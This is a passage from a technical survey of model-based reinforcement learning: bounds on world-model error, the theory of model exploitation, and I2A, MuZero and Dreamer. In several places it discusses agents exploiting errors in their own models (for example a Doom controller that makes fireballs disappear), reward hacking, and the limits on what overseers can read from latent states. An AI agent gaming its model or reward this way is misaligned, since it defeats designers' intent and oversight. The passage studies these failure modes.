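|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

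which gives 0.83 for the shorter horizon and 49.7 for the longer one.

No general bound can be lower, because a simple case reaches it. In this case, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's estimate is 50.3.

These figures apply to a single policy chosen independently of the model's errors. If an agent picks the policy that the model rates highest, its loss compared with the best policy can be up to twice the bound, because the model may underrate the best policy and overrate the one the agent picks. Searching over many policies makes overrating likely. If 100 policies all succeed half the time and the model's ratings contain independent random errors of typically 10 percentage points, the highest rating will usually be around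 75%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a model being wrong in the policy's favor.

### When the model prefers the wrong policy

An error in value does no harm if the agent still makes the right choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by the order in which a model ranks policies. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

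J(π) > J(π′) in reality, but J(π′) > J(π) in the model,

where J is a policy's expected total reward.

A robot might have to choose between a shortcut and a detour. Its model predicts that the shortcut will work 90% of the time, but it actually works 30% of the time. The detour works 70% of the time, as the model predicts. If the robot picks the route with the higher predicted success rate, it will take the shortcut and succeed 30% of the time instead of 70%. If the model had predicted 65% for the shortcut, it would still have been wrong by 35 points, but the robot would have taken the detour.

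The Doom controller that made fireballs disappear seems to fit this definition, since its tricks scored higher in the model than real dodging did. The failure at τ = 0.1 is different because if the monsters never fire, nearly every policy gets a perfect score, so the scores barely distinguish good policies from bad ones.

The paper's main theorem is that, with finitely many states and actions, exploitation is almost unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large set of policies. A set counts as large if it includes some policy and every other policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The only exceptions are a model that gives every policy the same score and a model whose scores put all the policies in the same order as their real performance.

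The proof compares how the two scores change as the policy changes. At any policy, one direction of change raises the real score fastest, and one raises the model's score fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change raises one score and lowers the other. A small step that way and a small step the opposite way give two policies whose order under the model's score is the reverse of their order under the real score. If the directions coincide throughout even a small region, the two rankings must agree everywhere, because both scores are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities.

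The theorem still holds if the agent considers only policies within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But it guarantees only that a wrongly ranked pair exists. The difference between the two policies may be tiny, and the agent may never encounter either of them. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

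A developer could instead restrict the agent to a short list of policies, but the problem remains even when the list contains only the robot's shortcut and detour. In this respect, world models compare poorly with reward functions. When a reward function does not quite match what its designers want, an agent may score highly by doing the wrong thing, which researchers call reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, apart from some special cases, any finite list of policies has some imperfect reward function that is safe from reward hacking. That function may rate two policies as equal when one is better, but it never rates the worse one higher.

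*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that no such guarantee holds for world models. Its counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns a reward at every step, another never does, and the third earns one in only one of the states. Every possible world model ranks these policies in the same order, so none can rank them differently but safely. An agent choosing among these three would pick the best one under any model, so the example only rules out a general guarantee. The paper leaves open when a safe but imperfect model exists for a finite list of policies.

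The simulation lemma can still guarantee that the model ranks a particular list of policies correctly, provided its error for each policy is less than half the smallest gap between their real values. The robot's options differ by 40 points, so errors below 20 points would not change their order. In practice, a developer would have to know the real values well enough to check this, and would then have little need for the model.

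The paper also asks how far ahead an agent can plan if its developers will tolerate small reversals. It calls a model ε-exploitable if reality prefers one policy by more than ε while the model prefers the other by more than ε. In the robot example, this is true for any ε below 20 points. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

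H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If the developers tolerate a reversal worth one step's maximum reward (ε = 1) and the model misplaces 1% of the probability (δ = 0.01), the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps would require a model that misplaces only 0.01%, so planning about ten times as far requires a model a hundred times as accurate. This is partly because the tolerance stays at one unit of reward while the total reward grows with the horizon. If the tolerance grows in proportion to the total, a model about ten times as accurate is enough.

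The formula is hard to apply to a model learned from video. δ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those that never appear in the data, and nobody can measure it for a game like Doom. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and an agent that sees the whole state.

### What the remedies achieve

Practical methods aim for less than a guarantee, and many begin by estimating where the model is likely to be wrong. A common way is to train an ensemble of several models from different random starting points or samples of the data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures this disagreement as the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. If three models put a ball at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, the disagreement is about 0.007, and if they put it at 0, 1 and 2 metres,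 it is about 0.67. An overseer can also use this measure to identify unreliable imagined results, unless all the models make the same mistake.

This measure can be used to make uncertain behaviour less attractive. Zidan and colleagues describe MOPO, a method from 2020 that subtracts from each imagined reward a penalty proportional to the ensemble's uncertainty. In the robot example, a penalty of 25 points would lower the shortcut's rating from 90 to 65, and the robot would take the detour. MOReL, also from 2020, is harsher because an imagined rollout gets stuck if it enters a highly uncertain region.

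Penalties can also rule out good options that the data don't cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The recorded data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time, and the ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about the second. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the first machine, even if the second pays more. Without a penalty, an agent that remembers its results tries the second machine briefly and then settles on the better one. Compared with always playing the first machine, this loses a little when the second is worse and gains a lot when it is much better.

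Another remedy is to keep imagined rollouts short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started many rollouts from states the agent had visited, ran each for only a few steps and trained the policy on the results. At every step, a randomly chosen member of the ensemble made the prediction, so a policy that exploited the errors of only one model would often fail. The method learned faster than earlier model-based methods and eventually did as well as the best model-free agents. Janner and colleagues conclude that ensembles and short rollouts together are enough to prevent model exploitation. Their conclusion is based on what their agents learned on the tasks they tried, and the later theorem still implies that wrongly ranked pairs of policies exist.

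Taken literally, their initial theory did not support using the model at all, because its bound on the real score was best when rollouts had zero steps. They then measured how quickly the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error grew more slowly with more data, and a revised bound that used this measurement could be best with rollouts of one or more steps.

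Short rollouts can also help when an agent plans at decision time. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual total rewards on one task, swinging up a two-part pendulum. It suggests that the differences are probably small because the horizon is short and the agent replans at every step.

Ni and colleagues question whether rollouts need to be short. After a short rollout, the agent must estimate the value of everything that follows, and this estimate is often too high for actions missing from the data. With γ = 0.99, the estimate keeps 95% of its full weight after a 5-step rollout, but only 8% after 256 steps. Their method, NEUBAY, stops a rollout when the ensemble becomes too uncertain, and often continues for 64 to 512 steps. On 33 recorded datasets, it did about as well as the leading cautious methods and achieved the best results to date on seven. When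 they limited it to short rollouts, it badly overestimated values and failed. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on Janner and colleagues' method and also uses the model's uncertainty to adapt rollout length.

These methods work around the model's errors without correcting them. Gathering real data where the model is inaccurate addresses the errors more directly. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed alternating between playing the real game and retraining the world model, and rewarding the agent for visiting situations that M predicts badly. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports that as few as 50 real trajectories can adapt a pretrained model to a completely new environment.

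When more real data would be dangerous or expensive to collect, people may be able to point out the model's errors. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose showing a person two imagined rollouts and asking which is more realistic. In their example, one rollout reaches the goal of a maze in three steps by passing through a wall, and the other goes around the wall in seven steps. Someone asked which performs the task better might choose the first and so reinforce the error.

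RENEW uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide which rollouts to compare. On 10 by 10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number from random starting points raised it to 93.2%. On Sokoban, RENEW reduced the model's error by about a third after 100,000 comparisons, while random choice made the model slightly worse. A program that knew the true rules supplied the answers. People make mistakes, so they might need more comparisons. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's errors and uncertainty, but did not test whether an agent trained in the repaired model would stop exploiting it.

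## Imagination-Augmented Agents and MuZero: planning with imagined rollouts

An agent can sometimes do well with a flawed world model if it learns how much to rely on the model's predictions. Weber and colleagues designed the Imagination-Augmented Agent, or I2A, to do this. Before each move, I2A runs a few short rollouts, and a neural network extracts the information from them that has proved useful for choosing moves.

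### From imagined frames to a move

Given the current frame and an action, I2A's world model outputs a probability distribution for the colour of every pixel in the next frame, and another for the reward. Weber and colleagues trained it on games played by a partly trained model-free agent, because an agent that moves at random earns too few rewards for the model to learn from. They then kept the model's weights fixed and trained the other parts of the agent by trial and error in the real game.

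The agent runs one rollout for each possible first move. A small network, the rollout policy, picks the moves that follow. It does this without using imagined rollouts itself, but it is trained to copy the full agent's choices, so the rollouts resemble what the agent would do. The copy is somewhat more random than the full agent, which may help the rollouts include some alternatives.

An encoder network then processes each rollout from the last frame to the first and condenses it into a list of numbers. Weber and colleagues chose this order because planners usually carry value back from later states to earlier ones, but the order made little difference. The final network receives all these lists, along with the output of a model-free path, an ordinary image network that processes only the real frame. With this path, the agent can still choose a sensible move when the rollouts are useless.

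### Sokoban with a good model and a bad one

I2A solved 85% of Sokoban levels using five-step rollouts. A standard model-free agent solved fewer than 60% after a billion steps of training, and an enlarged version with slightly more parameters than I2A solved 70%. To test whether the predictions mattered, and not just the extra networks, Weber and colleagues replaced the world model with one that returned the current frame unchanged, and the agent did far worse.

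Longer rollouts helped, with diminishing returns. Three steps were clearly better than one, five were better than three, and fifteen raised the success rate above 90% but slowed the agent considerably. Even the longest rollouts covered less than a third of a typical 50-move solution, but that is often enough to show that a push would leave a box stuck against a wall. I2A also did better on unfamiliar levels. After training only on four-box levels, it solved 53% of seven-box levels, compared with 23% for the standard agent.

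Weber and colleagues then gave I2A a much worse world model by using a smaller network, whose rollouts soon contained missing or duplicated objects. I2A still performed about as well as before, and even slightly better. They put the improvement down to random differences in how training started, though the noise in the rollouts may also have helped.

For comparison, "Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning" also tested an agent without the encoder. This agent scored each move with a fixed formula that added the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the last imagined state. With the accurate model, it did about as well as the standard model-free agent. With the poor model, it did far worse.

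The fixed formula treats every prediction as correct. If the fifth frame of a rollout contains an extra box on a target, the formula may add a point for it, making the rollout's first move look better than it is. I2A's encoder can learn to avoid this because its training depends on real results. If the fifth frame doesn't help the agent earn real points, training reduces that frame's influence, while the first two frames can keep theirs. In principle, the encoder could also learn that a second copy of the player means a rollout has gone wrong.

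However, the encoder can only learn about errors that occur during training, so a model that fails in a new way in an unfamiliar situation could still mislead it.

An overseer can watch I2A's imagined frames before the agent moves and see if a box has vanished. It is harder to tell how much the agent relies on any of those frames, and the predicted rewards don't reveal this either. Weber and colleagues trained a version of I2A whose model predicted frames but no rewards. After three billion steps it performed nearly as well as the original, so the frames alone must have contained most of what the agent needed.

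Predicting frames also makes a world model reusable. In MiniPacman, a simple maze game with ghosts, Weber and colleagues used one model for five tasks with different scoring rules. I2A beat the standard agent on all five. On Hunt, where rewards are rare, I2A scored 334, compared with −35 for the standard agent and 33 for the version with the unchanging frame. On the regular game, the version with the unchanging frame scored slightly higher than I2A, 919 to 859.

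### MuZero's three learned functions

MuZero plans without predicting frames. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which appeared in *Nature* a year later. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, used the rules of each board game to compute the position each move would lead to. MuZero learns three functions to use in place of those rules.

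The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state, MuZero's term for a latent state:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).

The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).

The prediction function f estimates from a hidden state how likely each action is to be a good choice, and how much total reward will follow:

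pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

The probabilities pᵏ are called the policy prior because they guide the search before it has tested any moves. MuZero receives a list of legal moves for the real position but not for the imagined ones. Its search can therefore place a stone on an occupied point or continue after the game has ended, although training teaches the prior to give such moves little weight.

### One step of Monte Carlo tree search

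MuZero decides on each move with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching tree of possible futures one state at a time. Each addition to the tree is a simulation. It starts at the current position and repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value the search has found after action a, P(a) is the prior probability of a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N is the total number of tries across all actions in that state. The second term favours actions that have a high prior probability and that the search has seldom tried. In the full formula, the factor shown here as 1.25 grows very slowly with N.

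Suppose a player in a puzzle can move up or left, and the search has already run four simulations. These are the scores:

| Move | Prior P | Times tried | Average value Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.975 |
| Left | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 2/2 = 1.000 |

Moving left has the lower average but the higher score, so the fifth simulation goes left. The tree already contains the state after that move, and the search now picks an untried move from there. The dynamics function predicts a reward of 0 and a new hidden state, and the prediction function gives the new state a value of 0.9.

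The search then updates the averages along the path it took. If there are no rewards on the way and no discounting, the new average for left is (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7, from two tries. The next scores are about 1.02 for up and 1.07 for left, so the search goes left again.

After the search, MuZero picks its real move according to how often it tried each move during the search. If it stopped after five simulations, it would move up with probability 3/5 and left with probability 2/5, unless a temperature setting made the choice less random. In practice, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

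Tree search can use a lot of computation. On Sokoban, Weber and colleagues found that tree search with a nearly perfect model needed about 25,000 predicted steps per level to solve 87% of levels, while I2A needed about 1,400. I2A needed fewer steps because its rollout policy had learned which futures were worth examining.

An overseer can read the moves on the tree's most visited branch because they are ordinary game moves. Chung and colleagues tested how well such plans predict an agent's later actions. The states between the moves are much harder to read because of how MuZero learns them.

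### Training on reward, value and policy

To train the three functions, the program encodes the first position in a stretch of a recorded game. It then applies the dynamics function five times, using the actions MuZero took in the game, and compares the predictions at each step with the record.

Training adjusts the three functions together to reduce the errors in MuZero's predictions of reward, value and policy. The predicted reward should match the reward that MuZero received. The predicted value should match the final result in a board game or, in Atari, the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. The predicted policy should match the proportions in which the search tried each move, so the prior gradually comes to reflect the results of earlier searches.

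This training never compares the hidden state with a real frame. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the step from one hidden state to the next has no training target of its own. The hidden state can hold any numbers that lead to good predictions of reward, value and policy.

MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero in Go, even though AlphaZero was given the rules. In Atari, it beat R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, in 42 of 57 games. MuZero's play in Go also kept improving as its search time increased to 10 seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training, and it matched AlphaZero's search with the real rules. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate than in Go.

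Later versions extended the method. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes Stochastic MuZero, which handles games of chance such as backgammon, and Sampled MuZero, which handles very large or continuous sets of actions. EfficientZero also trains the predicted hidden state to match the one that the representation function computes from the real next observation.

### What a value-equivalent model can leave out

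Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) gave a theoretical basis for models like MuZero's in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They start from the Bellman update, a basic step in calculating the value of a policy π:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)].

A Bellman update is the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted value v(s′) of the state s′ that it leads to, where v is any function that gives each state a value. Given a set of policies and a set of functions v, a model is value equivalent to the real environment if it produces the same updates as the environment for all of them. The model can predict the wrong next state as long as the error doesn't change these updates.

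Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for reaching a door two steps away, and nothing else affects its score. One route is clear, but on the other the robot knocks over a vase on its first step. With γ = 0.9, both routes are worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A model that wrongly predicts the vase will stay upright also gives 9 for both. It is value equivalent for every policy, provided the functions depend only on the robot's position. If the designers deducted 5 points for breaking the vase, the second route would be worth −5 + 9 = 4, and a model that ignored the vase would get this wrong.

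A hole in the floor is different, because falling in would stop the robot from reaching the door and so change its score. A value-equivalent model has to account for dangers to the reward, but it can leave out any harm that the reward function doesn't count. These may be the harms an overseer most needs to see, since the agent has no incentive to avoid them.

Grimm and colleagues present the freedom to ignore details as an advantage. A small network can't represent everything, and if it uses its capacity to predict states as accurately as possible, it may get some values wrong that it could otherwise have got right. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also treats it as an advantage that such models can ignore whatever is unrelated to the task.

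This freedom shrinks as the model has to give correct updates for more policies and functions. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 free numbers. If the model must give correct updates for four sufficiently different policies and five independent functions, at most 200 remain free. With ten independent functions, none remain free, and only the true model meets the requirement. Designers could therefore make a model retain more information about the environment by training it to predict several kinds of outcome, including harms that the agent's reward ignores.

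### How far MuZero's model can evaluate other policies

MuZero's training only approaches value equivalence. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that when outcomes involve chance, the values that minimise MuZero's value loss generally differ from those that a correct Bellman update gives, even if the model has the true transition probabilities.

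Environments without chance also cause problems. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three such tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. They fed sequences of actions into each agent's model and compared the total reward it predicted with the total from the real environment.

The models' predictions for the agents' own behaviour were very accurate one or two steps ahead, but errors grew steadily with the number of steps, even within the five or ten steps used in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policies that had produced their data. He and colleagues also tried every possible sequence of four or eight actions and found larger errors for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose.

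This limits how much an agent can improve by planning. On the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training evaluated the better policies that the same agents learned later very inaccurately. A search can't reliably find a good strategy if the model doesn't predict that it will do well.

Jinke He and colleagues also replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions so that the search could explore freely. To isolate the model's contribution, they estimated the value of each new state with random rollouts in the model instead of the learned value function. Without the learned prior, search with the learned model failed completely on the spacecraft task and Breakout. With the prior restored, planning did better than the prior alone on the pole and spacecraft tasks, but the improvement was much smaller than with a perfect model.

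The prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search close to the agent's usual behaviour, where the model is most accurate. This may make MuZero less prone to model exploitation. However, the model is less useful to an overseer who wants to test alternatives, because its predictions are least accurate when the agent does something quite different from usual.

### How much the search contributes

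Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much MuZero gains from each use of its search. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban, a small version of Go, two Atari games and controlling three simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full MuZero.

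| Where the agent used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, only one step of lookahead to compute training targets | 46.7% |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| For both | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose moves when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from using search during training. At test time, search helped much only in Go and Acrobot, the task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. Even in Sokoban, the gain was slight. A developer could therefore switch off search after training, often with little loss of performance, but an overseer would then have no search tree to inspect.

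Agents also learned reasonably good policies when their search went only two steps deep during training, even for Sokoban and Go. Too much search could hurt performance. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations at test time to 625, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below normal MuZero's.

Errors in the world model explain only part of this. In another test, the researchers gave the agent the real simulator but had it try every action in turn, without guidance from the prior. Its performance collapsed even with perfect predictions, because the value function was also unreliable for actions that the agent rarely took.

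*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about more recent agents. Adding search to an agent called MR.Q made it perform worse, even though MR.Q's model was more accurate than that of TD-MPC2, an agent that benefits from search. The paper also proves that random search can fail over long horizons even when the model and value estimates are perfect, because it tries only a tiny share of the possible action sequences.

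Planners can do better by searching more widely or by replanning more often. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) examined planners that rank action sequences by a score computed from latent states, and found that they often passed over a sequence that would have succeeded. Replanning always raised the success rate when each search was the same size. But when the total amount of search was equal, planning once did better on PushT, succeeding in 70 of 144 attempts compared with 52 for replanning. On PointMaze, a navigation task, replanning did better even with less total search. A plan made once is easier to oversee, because a person can check all of it before the agent starts, and the PushT result suggests that planning once need not always reduce performance.

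Another option is to train the planner, much as I2A learned to use its rollouts. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) presents RP1, which learns to improve a candidate plan. It matched or beat hand-designed planners with 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries to the world model. But unlike I2A, which learned from results in the real game, RP1 trains inside a fixed world model and can learn to exploit that model's errors. Further Dyna-style training reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

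### Decoding the hidden states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that draws the board or screen from the hidden state, to find out what the hidden states contain. They did this for Go on a small board, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder had no consistent effect on how well the agents played. Hamrick and colleagues had also found that training MuZero to reconstruct observations barely changed its behaviour, so making the model more readable may do little harm to its play.

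In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate for familiar positions. In the Atari games, the decoder often left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. The ghosts kill the player, so an overseer who relied on these pictures could miss the main danger in the game.

A decoded picture can omit something the agent is using, so the missing ball doesn't prove that the hidden state lacked it. The agent scored about 359 points per game, which would be hard to do without tracking the ball. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds very little to the decoder's training error.

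Conversely, if the robot's hidden state is the same whether the vase is standing or broken, no decoder can distinguish the two cases. The decoded picture could be an average of both, like the half-fireball in Doom, and show a slightly faded vase even just after the robot has knocked it over.

Predictions further ahead were less reliable. The decoded positions stayed roughly accurate through long rollouts in the board games, but for only about five steps in Atari, which was the length of the rollouts in training.

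Guei and colleagues then decoded a whole search tree from Gomoku. Some branches continued after Black had won, and in one, White also completed a row of five. The decoded boards were blurry for these impossible positions, but MuZero still correctly evaluated the positions as wins for Black. In a wider test, its value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model partly because its search averages the values of many states. In Go, some of these values were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. Averaging can't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations, possibly because errors had built up.

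Guei and colleagues trained the decoder and the agent together, which probably made the hidden states more readable than those of an ordinary MuZero. *LePlanner* (2026) avoids this by training decoders for a finished world model, without letting them influence the controller. In a simple two-room environment, the decoded frames were almost identical to the real ones. On PushT, the decoder could locate the block and the pusher, but its images were too imprecise to treat blur as evidence of an error in the world model.

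Even a perfect decoder wouldn't guarantee that the imagined future is right. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) call a model faithful if its latent state preserves everything about the real state and its predictions match the latent states the agent later computes from real observations. This is a much stricter standard than value equivalence, since a faithful model for the delivery robot would have to include the vase. When they added noise to the predictions of an otherwise perfect model, a decoder could still recover the current state exactly, but the rollouts were wrong and the agent's score fell.

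Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested trained agents on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a jointed arm. TD-MPC2, which like MuZero learns from rewards and values without reconstructing frames, could solve tasks from images even when its rollouts were inaccurate. To see how, they removed the parts that predict reward, value and policy, and planned with the latent dynamics alone. Scores dropped sharply on the pendulum and pole tasks, where the rollouts bore almost no relation to what happened, because the removed parts had been making up for the bad predictions. Decoding such an agent's rollouts could show an overseer clear pictures of a future that will not occur, even if the agent completes its task.

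Some designers try to make the states readable from the start. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes COMET, which searches the same way as MuZero but represents each state as a set of object slots. *TACIT* (2026), a maze-solving system, works directly with images, so a person can view its intermediate states without a decoder. According to the paper, however, latent models may compress information better and generalise more widely.

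## Dreamer: learning behaviour from imagined experience

MuZero's hidden states only need to support predictions of reward, value and policy. The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and co-authors have developed since 2019, use latent states that must also contain enough information to reconstruct the agent's camera images. A Dreamer policy learns from imagined rollouts, but after training it acts without running any.

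The first three versions of Dreamer use a type of world model that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues designed for an earlier agent, PlaNet, in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018).

### A latent state in two parts

PlaNet's recurrent state-space model splits the latent state into a deterministic memory, hₜ, and a random part, zₜ:

Memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Prior: zₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)

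Posterior: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)

The symbol ~ means drawing a value at random from the distribution. The prior predicts zₜ before the frame oₜ arrives, and the posterior re-estimates it using the frame. Other networks then predict the reward and the frame from hₜ and zₜ. Later versions also predict whether the episode continues.

Suppose an agent in a maze opens a door for the first time. Its memory can hold the route so far, and the prior assigns probabilities to the rooms that might be behind the door. When the agent receives the next frame, the posterior concentrates on the actual room. In imagination there is no frame, so the model samples one possible room from the prior and continues the rollout from there.

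Hafner and colleagues tested each part alone. A purely deterministic model can predict only one future for each sequence of actions, and a planner can easily exploit its errors. A purely random model passes all its stored information through a new random draw at each step, so it tends to lose it. Both parts helped on all six simulated control tasks, and without the random part the agent did not learn at all. Hafner and colleagues suggest the tasks look random to an agent that can't see the whole starting state. The noise may also give the planner a safety margin, much as a higher temperature did for the Doom controller.

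### What each part of the loss does

PlaNet's training balances two aims, which are to reproduce the frames and to keep the prior close to the posterior. DreamerV3, the third Dreamer, divides the second aim into two terms:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The prediction loss, L_pred, is low when the model gives high probability to the real frame, reward rₜ and value of cₜ, which records whether the episode continued. Information about the newest frame can reach the decoder only through zₜ, so reducing this loss trains the posterior to store the frame's content in zₜ.

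KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prior was from the posterior. Suppose the monster in Doom throws a fireball in 10% of cases and the frame shows for certain whether it did. If the prior gave the fireball a probability of 10%, the divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 when the fireball appears and ln(1/0.9) = 0.11 when it doesn't, or 0.33 on average. The average would be 0.69 with a prior of 50% and 0.47 with a prior of 1%. It is lowest when the prior matches the true frequency.

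The dynamics loss and the representation loss measure the same divergence but change different networks. In each loss, sg marks the distribution that training treats as fixed. L_dyn moves the prior towards the posterior, which improves the model's predictions. L_rep moves the posterior towards the prior, so the state stores fewer unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves. L_rep has a weight of only 0.1 because a state with no information about the frame would be perfectly predictable but useless. The threshold of 1 also helps prevent this, since neither loss has any effect once the divergence falls below it.

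### Practice in imagination

PlaNet had no policy network. Before each action, it used the cross-entropy method to test 10,000 sequences of 12 actions in its model. On five of the six tasks, it performed about as well after 500 episodes as D4PG, a strong model-free agent, did after 100,000.

In *Dream to Control* (2019), Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues replaced this search with a policy that learns inside the model. The first Dreamer acts in the real environment, stores its experience, and trains the world model on stretches of it. The posterior turns each recorded frame into a latent state, which starts an imagined rollout of about 15 steps. At each step, the policy picks the action and the prior supplies the next state. The model generates no images during these rollouts, so a computer can run thousands of them at once.

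Two networks learn from the rollouts. The critic estimates the value of each latent state, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to choose actions that lead to high returns. The improved actor then collects more data in the real environment.

For each imagined step, the program works out a target return that combines the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, give the formula in this form:

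Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

Here v(sₜ₊₁) is the critic's estimate of the next state's value, and λ sets how much weight goes to the rest of the rollout instead of that estimate. At the end of the rollout, the critic's estimate replaces the rewards that would have followed. DreamerV3 uses λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.997, but the example below uses γ = 0.9 to make the discounting easier to see.

Suppose the actor imagines turning to a tree, striking it and collecting a piece of wood, for a reward of 1. The program works backwards from the last step.

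| Step | Predicted reward | Critic's value of next state | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Collect | 1 | 2.0 | 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.80 |
| 2. Strike | 0 | 0.6 | 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 2.80) = 2.42 |
| 1. Turn | 0 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 2.42) = 2.09 |

The critic learns to predict these returns. If it had predicted 1.5 from the starting state, the return of 2.09 would be better than expected, and DreamerV3 would make the actor more likely to turn to the tree. The first Dreamer instead computed how a slight change in each action would change the return, and adjusted the actor to increase it. It could do this because every step of its rollout was a neural network calculation.

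Suppose the model was wrong and there was no wood to collect. With a reward of 0 at the third step, the return from the first step would be 1.36, which is below 1.5, so the actor should have learned to turn to the tree less often. One false reward three steps ahead is enough to reverse what the actor learns, and this is how model exploitation can get into the policy. Going back to the real environment helps, because the model is then trained on new recordings in which the wood does not appear. Wu and colleagues also keep actor and critic training from changing the world model, since its predictions would otherwise drift towards being too optimistic.

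On 20 simulated control tasks, the first Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million steps. PlaNet averaged 332, and D4PG reached 786 after 100 million steps. The second version of Dreamer, from 2020, replaced the bell curves in zₜ with choices among discrete categories and surpassed human performance on Atari games.

### DayDreamer's robots

Wu and colleagues used the second version to train four physical robots without a simulator. A four-legged robot began on its back. It rolled over within five minutes, learned to stand 20 minutes later and was walking after about an hour. SAC, a model-free method, learned only to roll over in that time. The researchers then pushed the robot with a pole, and within ten more minutes of learning it could withstand light pushes or get back up quickly. The published learning curve comes from a single training run.

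In another experiment, a robot arm learned from camera images to move balls between two bins. It received 1 point for grasping a ball, lost 1 for dropping it in the same bin and earned 10 for dropping it in the other. Within eight hours it was picking up 2.5 objects a minute, which approached the speed of a person controlling the arm with a joystick. Two model-free agents learned only to grasp a ball and drop it back in the same bin.

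The walking robot's quick recovery also shows that an agent which keeps learning while it works can behave differently ten minutes after a test, so the result may no longer be useful to an overseer.

### DreamerV3: one configuration for many tasks

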